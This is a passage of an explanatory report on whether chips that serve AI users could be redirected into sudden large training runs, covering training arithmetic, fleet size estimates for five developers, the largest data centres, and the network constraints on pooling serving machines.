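# Serving fleets as a reserve for sudden large training runs

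## Why might chips that serve users count as a reserve for training?

A serving fleet is the set of chips on which an AI company runs its finished models for users. These chips compute the answer when someone asks a chatbot a question or another firm's software calls a model over the internet. The company also needs chips to train its models, and it mostly buys or rents the same kinds for both jobs. If it wanted to train an unusually large model at short notice, it could stop serving some users and use the freed chips for training. Its reserve is the capacity it could redirect this way without installing new hardware. Cloud companies, which own many of the chips that AI companies use, have a reserve in the same sense, and a government that took control of private fleets would acquire one.

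### Serving and training on the same chip

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with text. The text is split into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. To serve a request, a chip runs the request's tokens through the model's layers, multiplying them by the weights, to compute a probability for each possible next token. This is called a forward pass. The serving software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs another forward pass, repeating until the answer is complete, without changing the weights.

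Training also starts with a forward pass, but on text whose continuation the developer already has. The chip compares the model's prediction with the actual next token. It then runs a backward pass, which works back through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would have altered the error. An algorithm called the optimiser adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats with new text. Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), divides training into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and post-training, which tunes it to follow instructions and improves particular skills such as coding.

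Training and serving both consist overwhelmingly of multiplying large matrices, which AI chips, or accelerators, are designed to do quickly. *Hardware Accelerators for Generative AI*, an online text on chip design, describes them as hardware for the linear algebra of training and inference (serving). Its case study in running language models uses Amazon's Trainium, a chip named for training.

The two loads nevertheless strain different parts of a chip, and generating text strains the memory. *Memory-Bound Inference*, a set of personal study notes, gives the example of a model with 7 billion parameters, which takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. The chip must read all 14 gigabytes to produce one token for one user, which takes about 4.2 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100. In that time the H100 could do about 300 times as much arithmetic as the token requires. Operators use much of this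 spare capacity by processing many users' tokens together, so that the chip reads the parameters once for all of them. But the chip must then hold the stored context of every conversation. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reports that long conversations fill the fast memory and force operators to move the overflow to slower tiers.

Training normally processes many tokens at once, so arithmetic is more often the scarce resource. Training still needs more memory per parameter than serving, because the chips must hold the intermediate results of the forward pass and the optimiser's running records as well as the weights.

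Serving and training differ more sharply in how much their chips must communicate. A copy of a model that serves users runs on one chip or a modest group of chips. Traffic within a group can be heavy, and stored context sometimes has to move between machines, but the groups exchange little data because a request in one building does not depend on a request in another. In ordinary synchronous training, all the chips in the run must combine their results to update the weights at every step. This requires a fast network across the whole run, which a serving fleet does not need.

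Users notice delay at once. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI systems, therefore measures serving capacity as the number of AI agents a system can support while meeting targets for the wait before the first token and the output speed after that. No user waits on a training run, and a run can stop for an hour and resume from a saved copy of the weights. Delay still matters within a training step, though, because the step can't finish until the slowest chip does.

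Some serving hardware is no longer general-purpose. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, leading laboratories are evaluating purpose-built serving systems from Cerebras and Nvidia's Groq line, which prioritize very fast replies over total throughput. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* describes an Nvidia platform that splits serving between two sets of chips, one for the arithmetic-heavy phase and one for the memory-heavy phase. The larger the share of such equipment in a fleet, the less of the fleet an operator can count on for training.

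### The size of a training run

The unit of work is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as one addition or one multiplication. In a forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice that. As OpenAI's researchers explained in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, the chip has to work out derivatives for the parameters and again for the intermediate results, and each set costs about as much as the forward pass. The sum is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

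training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derived this rule and gave the condition under which it holds. The rule leaves out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which is a small part of the total as long as the model's internal width is much greater than a twelfth of the text's length in tokens. Very long texts don't meet this condition, so the rule underestimates the computation they require. It remains the usual convention, as *Truncate or Not?* (2026) confirms in its own accounting.

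The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, pre-training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the figure Meta gives.

That model is dense, meaning it uses every parameter for every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the rule counts only their active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026) lists one of these, Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters in total and 13 billion active. The rule gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training it on 17 trillion tokens. Using the total parameter count would overstate the compute thirtyfold.

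In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, the model generates many answers, a program scores them, and the optimiser shifts the weights towards the answers that scored well. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2 FLOP per parameter per token for generating the answers, 2 for evaluating them with a reference copy of the model, and the standard 6 for the update. Forward passes outside the update therefore account for 4 FLOP in every 10. Operators set up serving machines to generate answers, so a fleet of them should suit this part of training better than it suits pre-training.

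### From installed chips to a run

Fleets mix many types of chip, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, divides each chip's rated speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is rated at about 2.3 times the speed of an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

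To find how fast a fleet could run 16-bit training, one multiplies its published number of H100e by 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the H100's rated 16-bit speed. Published H100e figures usually rest on the chip's 8-bit speed, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, but multiplying by that would double the answer. As a rough rule, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, halving the precision doubles the throughput. The choice of precision therefore seldom changes the H100e count, because most chips slow down by the same factor when they go from 8 bits to 16. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* multiplies speed by bit width, which gives the H100 the same score of roughly 15,800 at either precision. If a chip's 16-bit speed is not half its 8-bit speed, its H100e value for 16-bit training has to be recalculated by dividing its own 16-bit rating by the H100's.

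The 16-bit figure is conservative. Epoch AI believes that major laboratories now widely train in 8-bit formats, and a run that used them throughout could in principle be twice as large.

An H100e is also only a specification on paper, and it measures only arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The index of serving capacity also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Growth in a fleet's users or tokens served is therefore a poor guide to its growth as a training reserve.

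No chip reaches its rated speed in practice. Utilisation, or MFU (model FLOP utilisation), is the share of that speed that goes into useful model arithmetic. When Meta trained an early Llama model with 65 billion parameters on 2,048 chips, each chip processed about 380 tokens per second, or 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second by the rule of six. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) puts that run's utilisation at 49 per cent. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training by two Chinese companies on the H800, a version of the H100 with weaker memory and connections. For reinforcement learning they assume much lower utilisation, between 1 and 20 per cent across the two ranges they state, because generating answers leaves so much of the chips' arithmetic capacity idle.

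The size of the run that a fleet could carry out is then

C = N × P × a × u × e × t

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the first case |
|---|---|---|
| C | size of the run, in FLOP | about 9 × 10²⁵ |
| N | chips diverted from serving, in H100e | 100,000 |
| P | rated speed of one H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, in FLOP per second | 9.89 × 10¹⁴ |
| a | share of the diverted chips that can train and that the operator can pool | 1 |
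| u | utilisation | 0.35 |
| e | efficiency retained when the run spans several sites | 1 |
| t | length of the run, in seconds | 2.592 × 10⁶ (30 days) |

(Papers on scaling often write the rule of six as 6ND, with N for parameters. Here N always stands for chips.)

The first case assumes that every diverted chip can join the run and that no compute is lost between sites. At a utilisation of 0.35, 100,000 H100e would then produce about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, more than twice the compute used to pre-train the largest Llama 3 model. The fleet could do that pre-training in about 13 days, while the 16,000 H100s Meta used would need about 79 days at the same utilisation. The fleet's monthly output is still under a fifth of the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI attributes to xAI's Grok 4, which it lists as the largest known run.

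The formula multiplies its factors together, so an error in any one of them changes the answer by the same proportion. If the month were spent on reinforcement learning at a utilisation of 0.10, the total would fall to 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The values of a and e are much harder to estimate than u, because they depend on how operators have wired their serving machines and how far apart the sites are.

### Which chips belong to the reserve

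An AI company divides its computing among three uses: final training runs, other research, and serving users. A final run is the training that produces a released model, including its post-training. Other research consists of experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data, and training models that the company never releases.

Final training runs take a small part of the research budget. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that 9.6 per cent of it went to final runs. They put the share at 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending in stock-market filings. Final runs probably made up a somewhat larger share of the FLOP than of the spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

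Serving uses a large share of compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts research and development at about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025, which leaves roughly half for serving. An older theoretical argument, in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, gives a reason to expect a roughly even split. A developer can often get the same quality of answer by training a model longer and using less compute on each reply, or the reverse. If a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for serving, and ten times the training would allow a tenth of the serving, it could get the same quality with 20 units instead of 101. A lopsided split is therefore wasteful as long as such trades are available, which they may not always be.

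Only the chips that serve users are a reserve. Estimates of a laboratory's research capacity leave them out because they appear to be committed to customers. Chips in a final training run are already training, so redirecting them adds nothing. In an emergency, a laboratory would surely move its other research chips to a large run too, but those estimates already include them.

The size of a laboratory's final training run depends on how it chose to divide its budget, so the largest model it has trained understates what it could do. If final runs take a tenth of research spending and research takes half of all compute spending, final runs account for about a twentieth of compute spending. The two shares come from different years, so this is only an illustration. The laboratory could have chosen a larger run by leaving less compute for experiments or customers, and it would need the experiments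 less if it already knew which methods worked.

A company can count a serving chip in its own reserve only if it has operational control, the practical and contractual power to decide what the chip works on. Cloud companies own virtually all of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. The two developers procure and direct most of that capacity themselves, but their cloud partners also sell access to the same models from machines that the developers may be unable to reassign to research. Epoch AI estimates that its figures for the two companies' computing change by around 10 to 25 per cent depending on how it counts these machines. Where the cloud company decides what they do, they belong in its reserve, not the developer's.

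## How much serving capacity is installed, compared with the largest training clusters?

At the end of 2025, OpenAI probably used about 870,000 H100e to serve its users. The world's largest data centre held about 470,000 H100e at the time, and the largest known training run would have needed fewer than 200,000 running for three months. Anthropic's serving fleet was probably smaller, at around half a million H100e. For the other large developers, outsiders can estimate the whole fleet but have little evidence of how much of it serves users.

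### The fleets of five developers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity that five American developers use for research, training and serving. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are divisions of larger companies, and the estimates exclude chips their parent companies use for other purposes. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX acquired. The table gives Epoch AI's central estimates in millions of H100e, with ranges that have a 90 per cent chance of containing the true figure, according to its model.

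| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | OpenAI's own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's fleet and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | a rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's fleet and a guess at the division's share |
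| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | company statements about its chips |

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its capacity over time. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. In converting these figures to chips, Epoch AI gives 90 per cent weight to the reading that they cover only the power available to the computing equipment. If they also include cooling and other overheads, the same total can power fewer chips, and the estimate drops to just over a million H100e.

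Epoch AI then assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips that Nvidia had been selling shortly before. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. A GB200, from Nvidia's next generation, needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s, so it needs roughly 830 watts per H100e. The computing capacity of OpenAI's fleet could therefore more than quadruple in 2025 while its power only tripled. Across the whole fleet, a gigawatt supported about 900,000 H100e.

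OpenAI's cloud spending provides a separate check on the estimate from power. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI used these totals to estimate the company's rate of spending at the end of 2025, then divided by the going hourly price of one H100e. This gave 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power, but their ranges overlap.

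The estimate for Anthropic starts from a less reliable figure. According to Exame's *OpenAI diz a investidores que superou Anthropic em poder computacional* (2026), OpenAI told investors in April 2026 that Anthropic had ended 2025 with 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI was arguing that it was ahead, so it had a motive to choose a low number. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's, which points to a fleet smaller than 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it, since many of its chips are Amazon's and Google's own designs.

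For DeepMind and Meta's division, most of the uncertainty is about how the parent company divides its chips. Google had about 3.4 million H100e in operation, and Epoch AI assigns 46 per cent of them to DeepMind, with a range from a third to two-thirds. It assigns about half of Meta's chips to Meta Superintelligence Labs, based partly on analysts' remarks on a podcast. SpaceXAI's total is the most certain of the five because the company has stated how many chips it installed at its two main sites, though Epoch AI's documentation lists a total of 635,000, slightly above the announced 615,000.

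### The part that serves users

If half of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e served users, as Epoch AI's even split of 2025 spending implies, its serving fleet was 870,000 H100e. Uncertainty about the total fleet size alone widens that to between 630,000 and 1.1 million. The split covers the whole year, though, and the chips in use in December may have been divided differently.

Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on computing in 2024, including $5 billion on research and development, which would have left only about a quarter for serving. On those figures, the serving fleet grew from around 100,000 H100e to 870,000 in a year, about twice as fast as the fleet as a whole.

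Anthropic's share, by contrast, has fallen. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which covers the accounts the company published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, serving paying customers took at most 44 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27 per cent in the first half of 2026. Free users' requests also occupy chips, and adding the magazine's upper estimate for them raises the two shares to 49 and 34 per cent. The end of 2025 lies between the two periods, so Anthropic's serving fleet at that point was probably no larger than 400,000 to 580,000 H100e.

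An earlier press report is consistent with the estimate from the accounts, as long as Anthropic did much of its research on chips elsewhere. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) described Project Rainier, a group of Amazon data centres in three states where Anthropic was using a million Trainium2 chips. Most of them served users, and Anthropic moved a portion to training in the evenings. A million Trainium2 chips are equivalent to about 660,000 H100e, so the chips serving users amounted to at least 330,000 H100e.

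Neither Google nor Meta has published a comparable split. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that DeepMind used on the order of a million H100e for research and development, based on a budget line in Google's accounts that mainly covers shared AI research. That would leave around 600,000 for serving, but either number could be off by as much as 600,000. There is no usable evidence on how Meta divides its computing capacity. SpaceXAI probably spent less on serving than on research in 2024, and there is no firmer evidence for 2025.

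Anthropic's accounts are a reason not to apply OpenAI's even split to all five developers, which would give a combined serving fleet of about 3 million H100e. They also show how much the split depends on management's choices. Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool, and it kept most of them on research and internal work while customers wanted more than it could supply.

### Whose chips they are

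OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips on multi-year contracts. The company renting a chip normally decides what the chip runs, so it counts toward that company's reserve rather than the owner's until the lease ends.

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, its older data centre near Memphis, and part of the newer Colossus 2. Colossus 1 holds about 280,000 H100e, equal to 24 per cent of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. That was a fifth of the 1.4 million H100e that SpaceX had at the two sites in mid-2026, and Epoch AI estimates that about 1.1 million remained for SpaceXAI. A second lease, to Google from October 2026, covers roughly another 280,000, or a quarter of the remainder. Tom's Hardware reports that from early 2027 either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their agreement on 90 days' notice, so some of the rented capacity could return to SpaceX quickly.

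The gap between what the parent company owns and what its lab can use is larger at Google. About half of Google's AI computing belongs to its cloud business, and DeepMind's models probably account for only about a third of that. The rest of the cloud share, around 1.1 million H100e or a third of Google's operating fleet, runs other companies' work. To use those chips for a DeepMind training run, Google would have to take them from paying customers, including Anthropic.

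It is harder to decide whether a lab's fleet should include the machines on which cloud companies serve its models. Microsoft serves OpenAI's models, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft serve Anthropic's. Epoch AI includes these machines in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for them, but leaves Microsoft's out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI does not. Including them would increase OpenAI's fleet by up to about 25 per cent. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an earlier Epoch AI analysis, allowed for an increase of as much as 50 per cent.

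Epoch AI used payments to estimate how much of Anthropic's fleet consists of cloud partners' machines. Anthropic paid these partners about $360 million of its 2025 revenue, which suggests that customers spent roughly $1 billion on its models through them. That was between a fifth and a quarter of Anthropic's serving revenue. Since less than half of Anthropic's compute went to serving, the partners' machines make up about 10 per cent of its whole fleet.

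These percentages are of whole fleets, but all the machines in question are used for serving, so the percentage effect on the serving fleet alone is at least twice as large. Removing the partners' machines would cut Anthropic's serving fleet of 400,000 to 580,000 H100e by about 120,000, or 20 to 30 per cent. Adding Microsoft's machines could increase OpenAI's serving fleet of 870,000 H100e by half.

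### The largest sites

The obvious comparison for a serving fleet is the largest group of chips in one place. Epoch AI tracks AI data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements. The table shows how the size of the largest group has changed since 2024.

| Date | Largest site | Main user at the time | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1, Memphis | xAI | 100,000 |
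| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana (Project Rainier) | Anthropic | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI and Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Anthropic | 470,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Anthropic | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |

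The last figure comes from a later ranking by Epoch AI, which puts OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, second with 1,019,000 H100e. Colossus 2 has been growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed it at 946 megawatts in early November, and the later ranking lists it at 1,246. Chinese sites are much smaller. Alibaba's at Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100e in January 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 7 per cent of Colossus 2.

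From August 2024 to May 2026, the record doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. That trend is based on ten data points. When Epoch AI varied them within their likely errors, most of the results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and expects two sites to have more than 3 million H100e each around the start of 2028.

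At the end of 2025, OpenAI's serving fleet was nearly twice the size of the world's largest data centre and more than twice the size of Fairwater Atlanta, the largest site OpenAI used, which it shared with Microsoft. No single site was large enough, so a training run using the whole serving fleet would have had to span several.

### The largest training runs

The owner of a large data centre may divide it among several users or run many jobs there at once, so it is not necessarily one large training cluster. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024 to train its leading models, but the largest training run it disclosed the following year used 32,000. That run was for Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta never released. xAI trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle.

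The largest training run on record, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At a utilisation of 0.35, completing it in 90 days would take about 190,000 H100e, close to the size of Colossus 1 in early 2025. OpenAI's serving fleet at the end of 2025 was more than four times that size. If part of the run had lower utilisation, as reinforcement learning usually does, it would have needed more chips or more time.

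Developers' budgets give a similar comparison. If final runs took the same 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2025 as in 2024, they used an average of about 85,000 H100e over the year, a tenth of the serving fleet. Companies do not spread a final run evenly over twelve months, but doing the same work in three months would still take only about 340,000 H100e, well under half the serving fleet.

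The 9.6 per cent figure is a rough estimate, because Denain and Wu could not observe the cost of most final runs. They instead estimated each run's FLOP and converted it into dollars using assumed utilisation and rental prices. Their 22.6 per cent estimate for MiniMax is especially sensitive, because about 40 per cent of the company's training cost comes from a single video model whose cost they could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding MiniMax's video models lowers its share to about 12 per cent, which is probably too low because the total still includes research spending on those models. Even so, OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai each appear to have spent less than a quarter of their research compute on final runs.

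### Growth in 2026

Epoch AI has not yet published estimates of the five fleets for the end of 2026, but the fleets grew quickly before then. OpenAI's fleet grew about 17-fold in two years, and the central estimates imply that Anthropic's grew nearly sixfold in 2025 alone, although the 2024 figures are rougher. The world's stock of AI chips, measured in H100e, tripled in 2025.

Spending suggests that the two companies kept up this pace. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times the previous year's amount. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* reported that Anthropic's second-quarter bill for computing and infrastructure was four times that of a year earlier. Epoch AI cites forecasts that each company would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and expects their capacity in H100e to rise about fourfold,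 accounting for better chips. For OpenAI that would mean a fleet of about 7 million H100e.

Known sites account for only part of such a total. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as a user at twelve sites, but only five have chips in operation. Those five hold about 2.6 million H100e on Epoch AI's latest figures, and OpenAI shares three of them with Microsoft. The forecast could still be right, because in September 2026 Epoch AI's database covered only an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing. OpenAI has announced that it reached a much larger figure, 10 gigawatts in the United States, but that seems to include capacity that nobody has yet built. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* notes that the company had contracted 3 of those gigawatts in the previous 90 days.

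If OpenAI has 7 million H100e at the end of 2026 and still uses half of them to serve users, its serving fleet will be about 3.5 million H100e, or 2.4 times the size of Colossus 2. If serving has shrunk to a third of the fleet, as it has at Anthropic, the serving fleet will be 2.3 million, still about one and a half times the size of Colossus 2. Training runs may be catching up, though. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest could use around 2.5 million H100e within two years if training runs kept growing at their past rate.

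### The rest of the world's chips

By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e. Not all of this capacity was running, because new chips spend time in transit, in storage and in half-finished data centres. About 16 million H100e were in operation if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The central estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million. That is 38 per cent of the 16 million or 51 per cent of the 12 million, but slower installation would also reduce the estimates for Google and Meta. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably used less than half.

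Much of the remainder also runs finished models for users, though not chatbots. Meta had about 1.7 million H100e in operation and used roughly 800,000 for its core business, mainly the recommender systems that select which posts and advertisements people see. Many of these systems are large neural networks with the same general design as language models, and they run on general-purpose chips. Meta therefore has a larger reserve than Meta Superintelligence Labs alone. But Meta's advertising business, which brings in more than $200 billion a year, depends on those chips, and some of them are already training recommender models.

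Google has comparable uses in advertising, search, translation and mapping, in addition to serving its cloud customers. Smaller developers train and serve their own language models, and other firms run models for images, sound, biology and robotics. Many companies also serve open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't control the machines that other firms use to serve it, so those machines count toward the reserve of whichever cloud company or customer does.

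## Can the serving machines at one site be pooled into a single training cluster?

An operator could probably pool most of the serving machines it installed in 2025 and 2026. Operators now often spread each copy of a large model over dozens or hundreds of chips, which requires the same kind of fast network as training. Machines connected only by the network that carries users' requests could train a dense model at roughly 40 to 75 per cent of normal speed, but would fall much further below normal speed with a mixture-of-experts model.

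### From the chip to the next building

Chips in a training run exchange data over several networks, which get slower as the distance grows. The fastest links connect the chips inside one server, usually eight of them. Nvidia's version, NVLink, moves 450 gigabytes (GB) per second in each direction on an H100. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), an account of how the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its systems, gives a figure of only 200 for the H800, of which about 160 is achievable. Nvidia's NVL72 extends NVLink to 72 chips in a single rack, at 900 GB per second per chip.

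Beyond the server or rack, accelerators communicate over the back-end network. Each chip typically has its own network card, rated at 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s), or 50 GB per second. The cards plug into leaf switches, which are connected by spine switches. Operators often save money by giving the upper layers less capacity than the chips below could use, a practice called oversubscription. At a ratio of 1:7, each chip gets a seventh of its normal network speed when all of them send data through the upper layer at once.

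Meta's network for Llama 3 had 16 chips in a rack and 3,072 in a pod, within which every chip could communicate at full speed. Eight pods made a cluster of 24,000 chips, with 1:7 oversubscription between pods. Si, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*, describe Meta's later design, which cuts the ratio to 1:2.8 and joins nearby buildings at that same ratio, so that more than 100,000 chips share one network. Messages between buildings take 30 times as long to arrive as messages within a rack. (Distant sites need dedicated fibre between them and are a separate problem.)

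The front-end network, which connects servers to users, storage and management systems, is much slower than the back-end network used for training traffic. *Folding Tensor and Sequence Parallelism for Memory-Efficient Transformer Training & Inference* (2026) describes a cluster of AMD chips with 400 Gb/s per chip for training traffic. A separate network for data and saved weights provides about 200 Gb/s per eight-chip server, or 25 Gb/s per chip. DeepSeek's storage network is twice as fast but has only an eighth of the capacity of its back-end network.

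### How a training run uses these links

A large model and its training records do not fit on one chip, so developers divide the work in several ways at once. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the matrices of each layer and must combine their partial results several times per layer. In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers and pass intermediate results from one to the next. In data parallelism, many copies of the model, each spread across its own group of chips, train on different text and exchange their results once per step.

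Tensor parallelism sends far more data between chips than data or pipeline parallelism does. For example, a dense model with 400 billion parameters might have 128 layers and represent each token in a layer by 16,384 numbers. Suppose it trains on 16,384 chips, with each copy of the model on 64 chips, split eight ways by tensor parallelism and eight ways by pipeline parallelism. If a step covers 16 million tokens, each of the 256 copies processes 62,500. Each chip then sends about 230 GB per step for tensor parallelism, about 25 GB for data parallelism and about half a gigabyte for pipeline parallelism.

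Sending 230 GB takes half a second over an H100's NVLink, nearly 5 seconds over the back-end network and more than a minute at 25 Gb/s. The chips are idle for much of that time because the next calculation needs the combined result. Developers therefore usually confine tensor parallelism to a single server. DeepSeek avoided it in training because of the H800's slower NVLink.

Data parallelism tolerates delay best, so it can span the slowest links. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta keeps each copy of the model within one building or one zone of a building, so that only the exchange between copies crosses between buildings. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings in a similar way, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*.

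Mixture-of-experts models add another kind of traffic. They contain sub-networks, called experts, that each process only some of the tokens. Expert parallelism puts the experts on different chips, so tokens travel across the network and back at nearly every layer. DeepSeek limited this traffic by sending each token to experts on at most four servers.

Training a mixture of experts still puts a heavy load on the network. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 2,048 chips at about 273 billion tokens a day, or 1,540 tokens per second per chip. If each token is sent to four servers at each of 58 layers, in both the forward and the backward pass, each chip must send roughly 15 GB per second. A 400 Gb/s link can carry three times that, but a 25 Gb/s link can carry only a fifth. Pooling ordinary servers over a front-end network is therefore a poor way to train a mixture of experts, unless all the experts in each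 copy of the model fit within a group of chips joined by faster links.

### Exchanging the gradients

The copies exchange gradients, which hold one number per parameter. At 16 bits per number, the gradient of a 400-billion-parameter model takes up 800 GB, or 12.5 GB per chip when split over 64 chips. The usual method sends the data round twice, first to add up the copies' gradients and then to distribute the total, so each chip sends about 25 GB.

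The step takes 6 × 400 billion × 16 million, or 3.8 × 10¹⁹, FLOP. Meta achieved 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per chip when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, the same number of chips would finish the arithmetic in 5.9 seconds.

| Speed per chip | Time for the exchange | Training speed if chips wait for the exchange | Training speed if it fully overlaps with the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
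| 400 Gb/s | 0.5 s | 92% | 100% |
| 200 Gb/s | 1 s | 85% | 100% |
| 100 Gb/s | 2 s | 75% | 100% |
| 25 Gb/s | 8 s | 42% | 73% |

Real runs fall between the last two columns. The backward pass finishes the gradients layer by layer, so chips can send some while they calculate others, but they can't complete the whole exchange this way. In the ideal case, 34 Gb/s per chip would be enough to keep the network from slowing the run.

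The example is close to Meta's practice. Meta spread each copy over 128 chips, which reduces the traffic per chip, but summed the gradients at 32-bit precision, which increases that traffic. With both changes, the exchange would be about 19 GB per chip.

Oversubscription in the upper layers of the network matters less than it seems. With a ratio of 1:7, each chip would still have 57 Gb/s, and the gradient exchange would take 3.5 seconds. The chips in a pod can also add up their gradients first and send one total to the other pods, so the slower links carry little traffic.

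Adding chips makes the network more important, unless the developer also enlarges the batch (the text processed in each step). With 100,000 chips and the same 16 million tokens, the arithmetic would take only about a second, but the exchange would take as long as before. The network can become the limit abruptly. In *RAPID-LLM* (2025), a simulation study, halving the back-end network's speed for a 405-billion-parameter model with a fixed batch made no difference up to 2,048 chips, but made training 1.64 times slower at 4,096.

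A mixture of experts is harder to synchronise than a dense model of the same total size, because a batch produces gradients for all the parameters but each token requires arithmetic only for the active ones. With 400 billion parameters in total and 13 billion active, the arithmetic in the example would take 0.2 seconds, less than the gradient exchange would take even at 400 Gb/s. Developers can compensate by spreading each copy of the model over more chips and using a larger batch. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, used batches of up to 63 million tokens, and a step on its 2,048 chips took about 20 seconds.

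### How operators build serving sites

The simplest way to serve a model is to put a complete copy on each server and send each request to any server with spare capacity. This requires only the front-end network, as long as the model and its users' conversations fit in one server's memory.

Many operators now use one group of machines to read the user's prompt, a stage called prefill, and another to generate the answer, a stage called decode. The stored context of the conversation has to move from the first group to the second before the answer can start. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) estimates that each chip needs about 33 GB/s (264 Gb/s) to keep this transfer from adding much to the user's wait. In that study, each copy of the model occupies only four chips, yet every chip has a 400 Gb/s network card.

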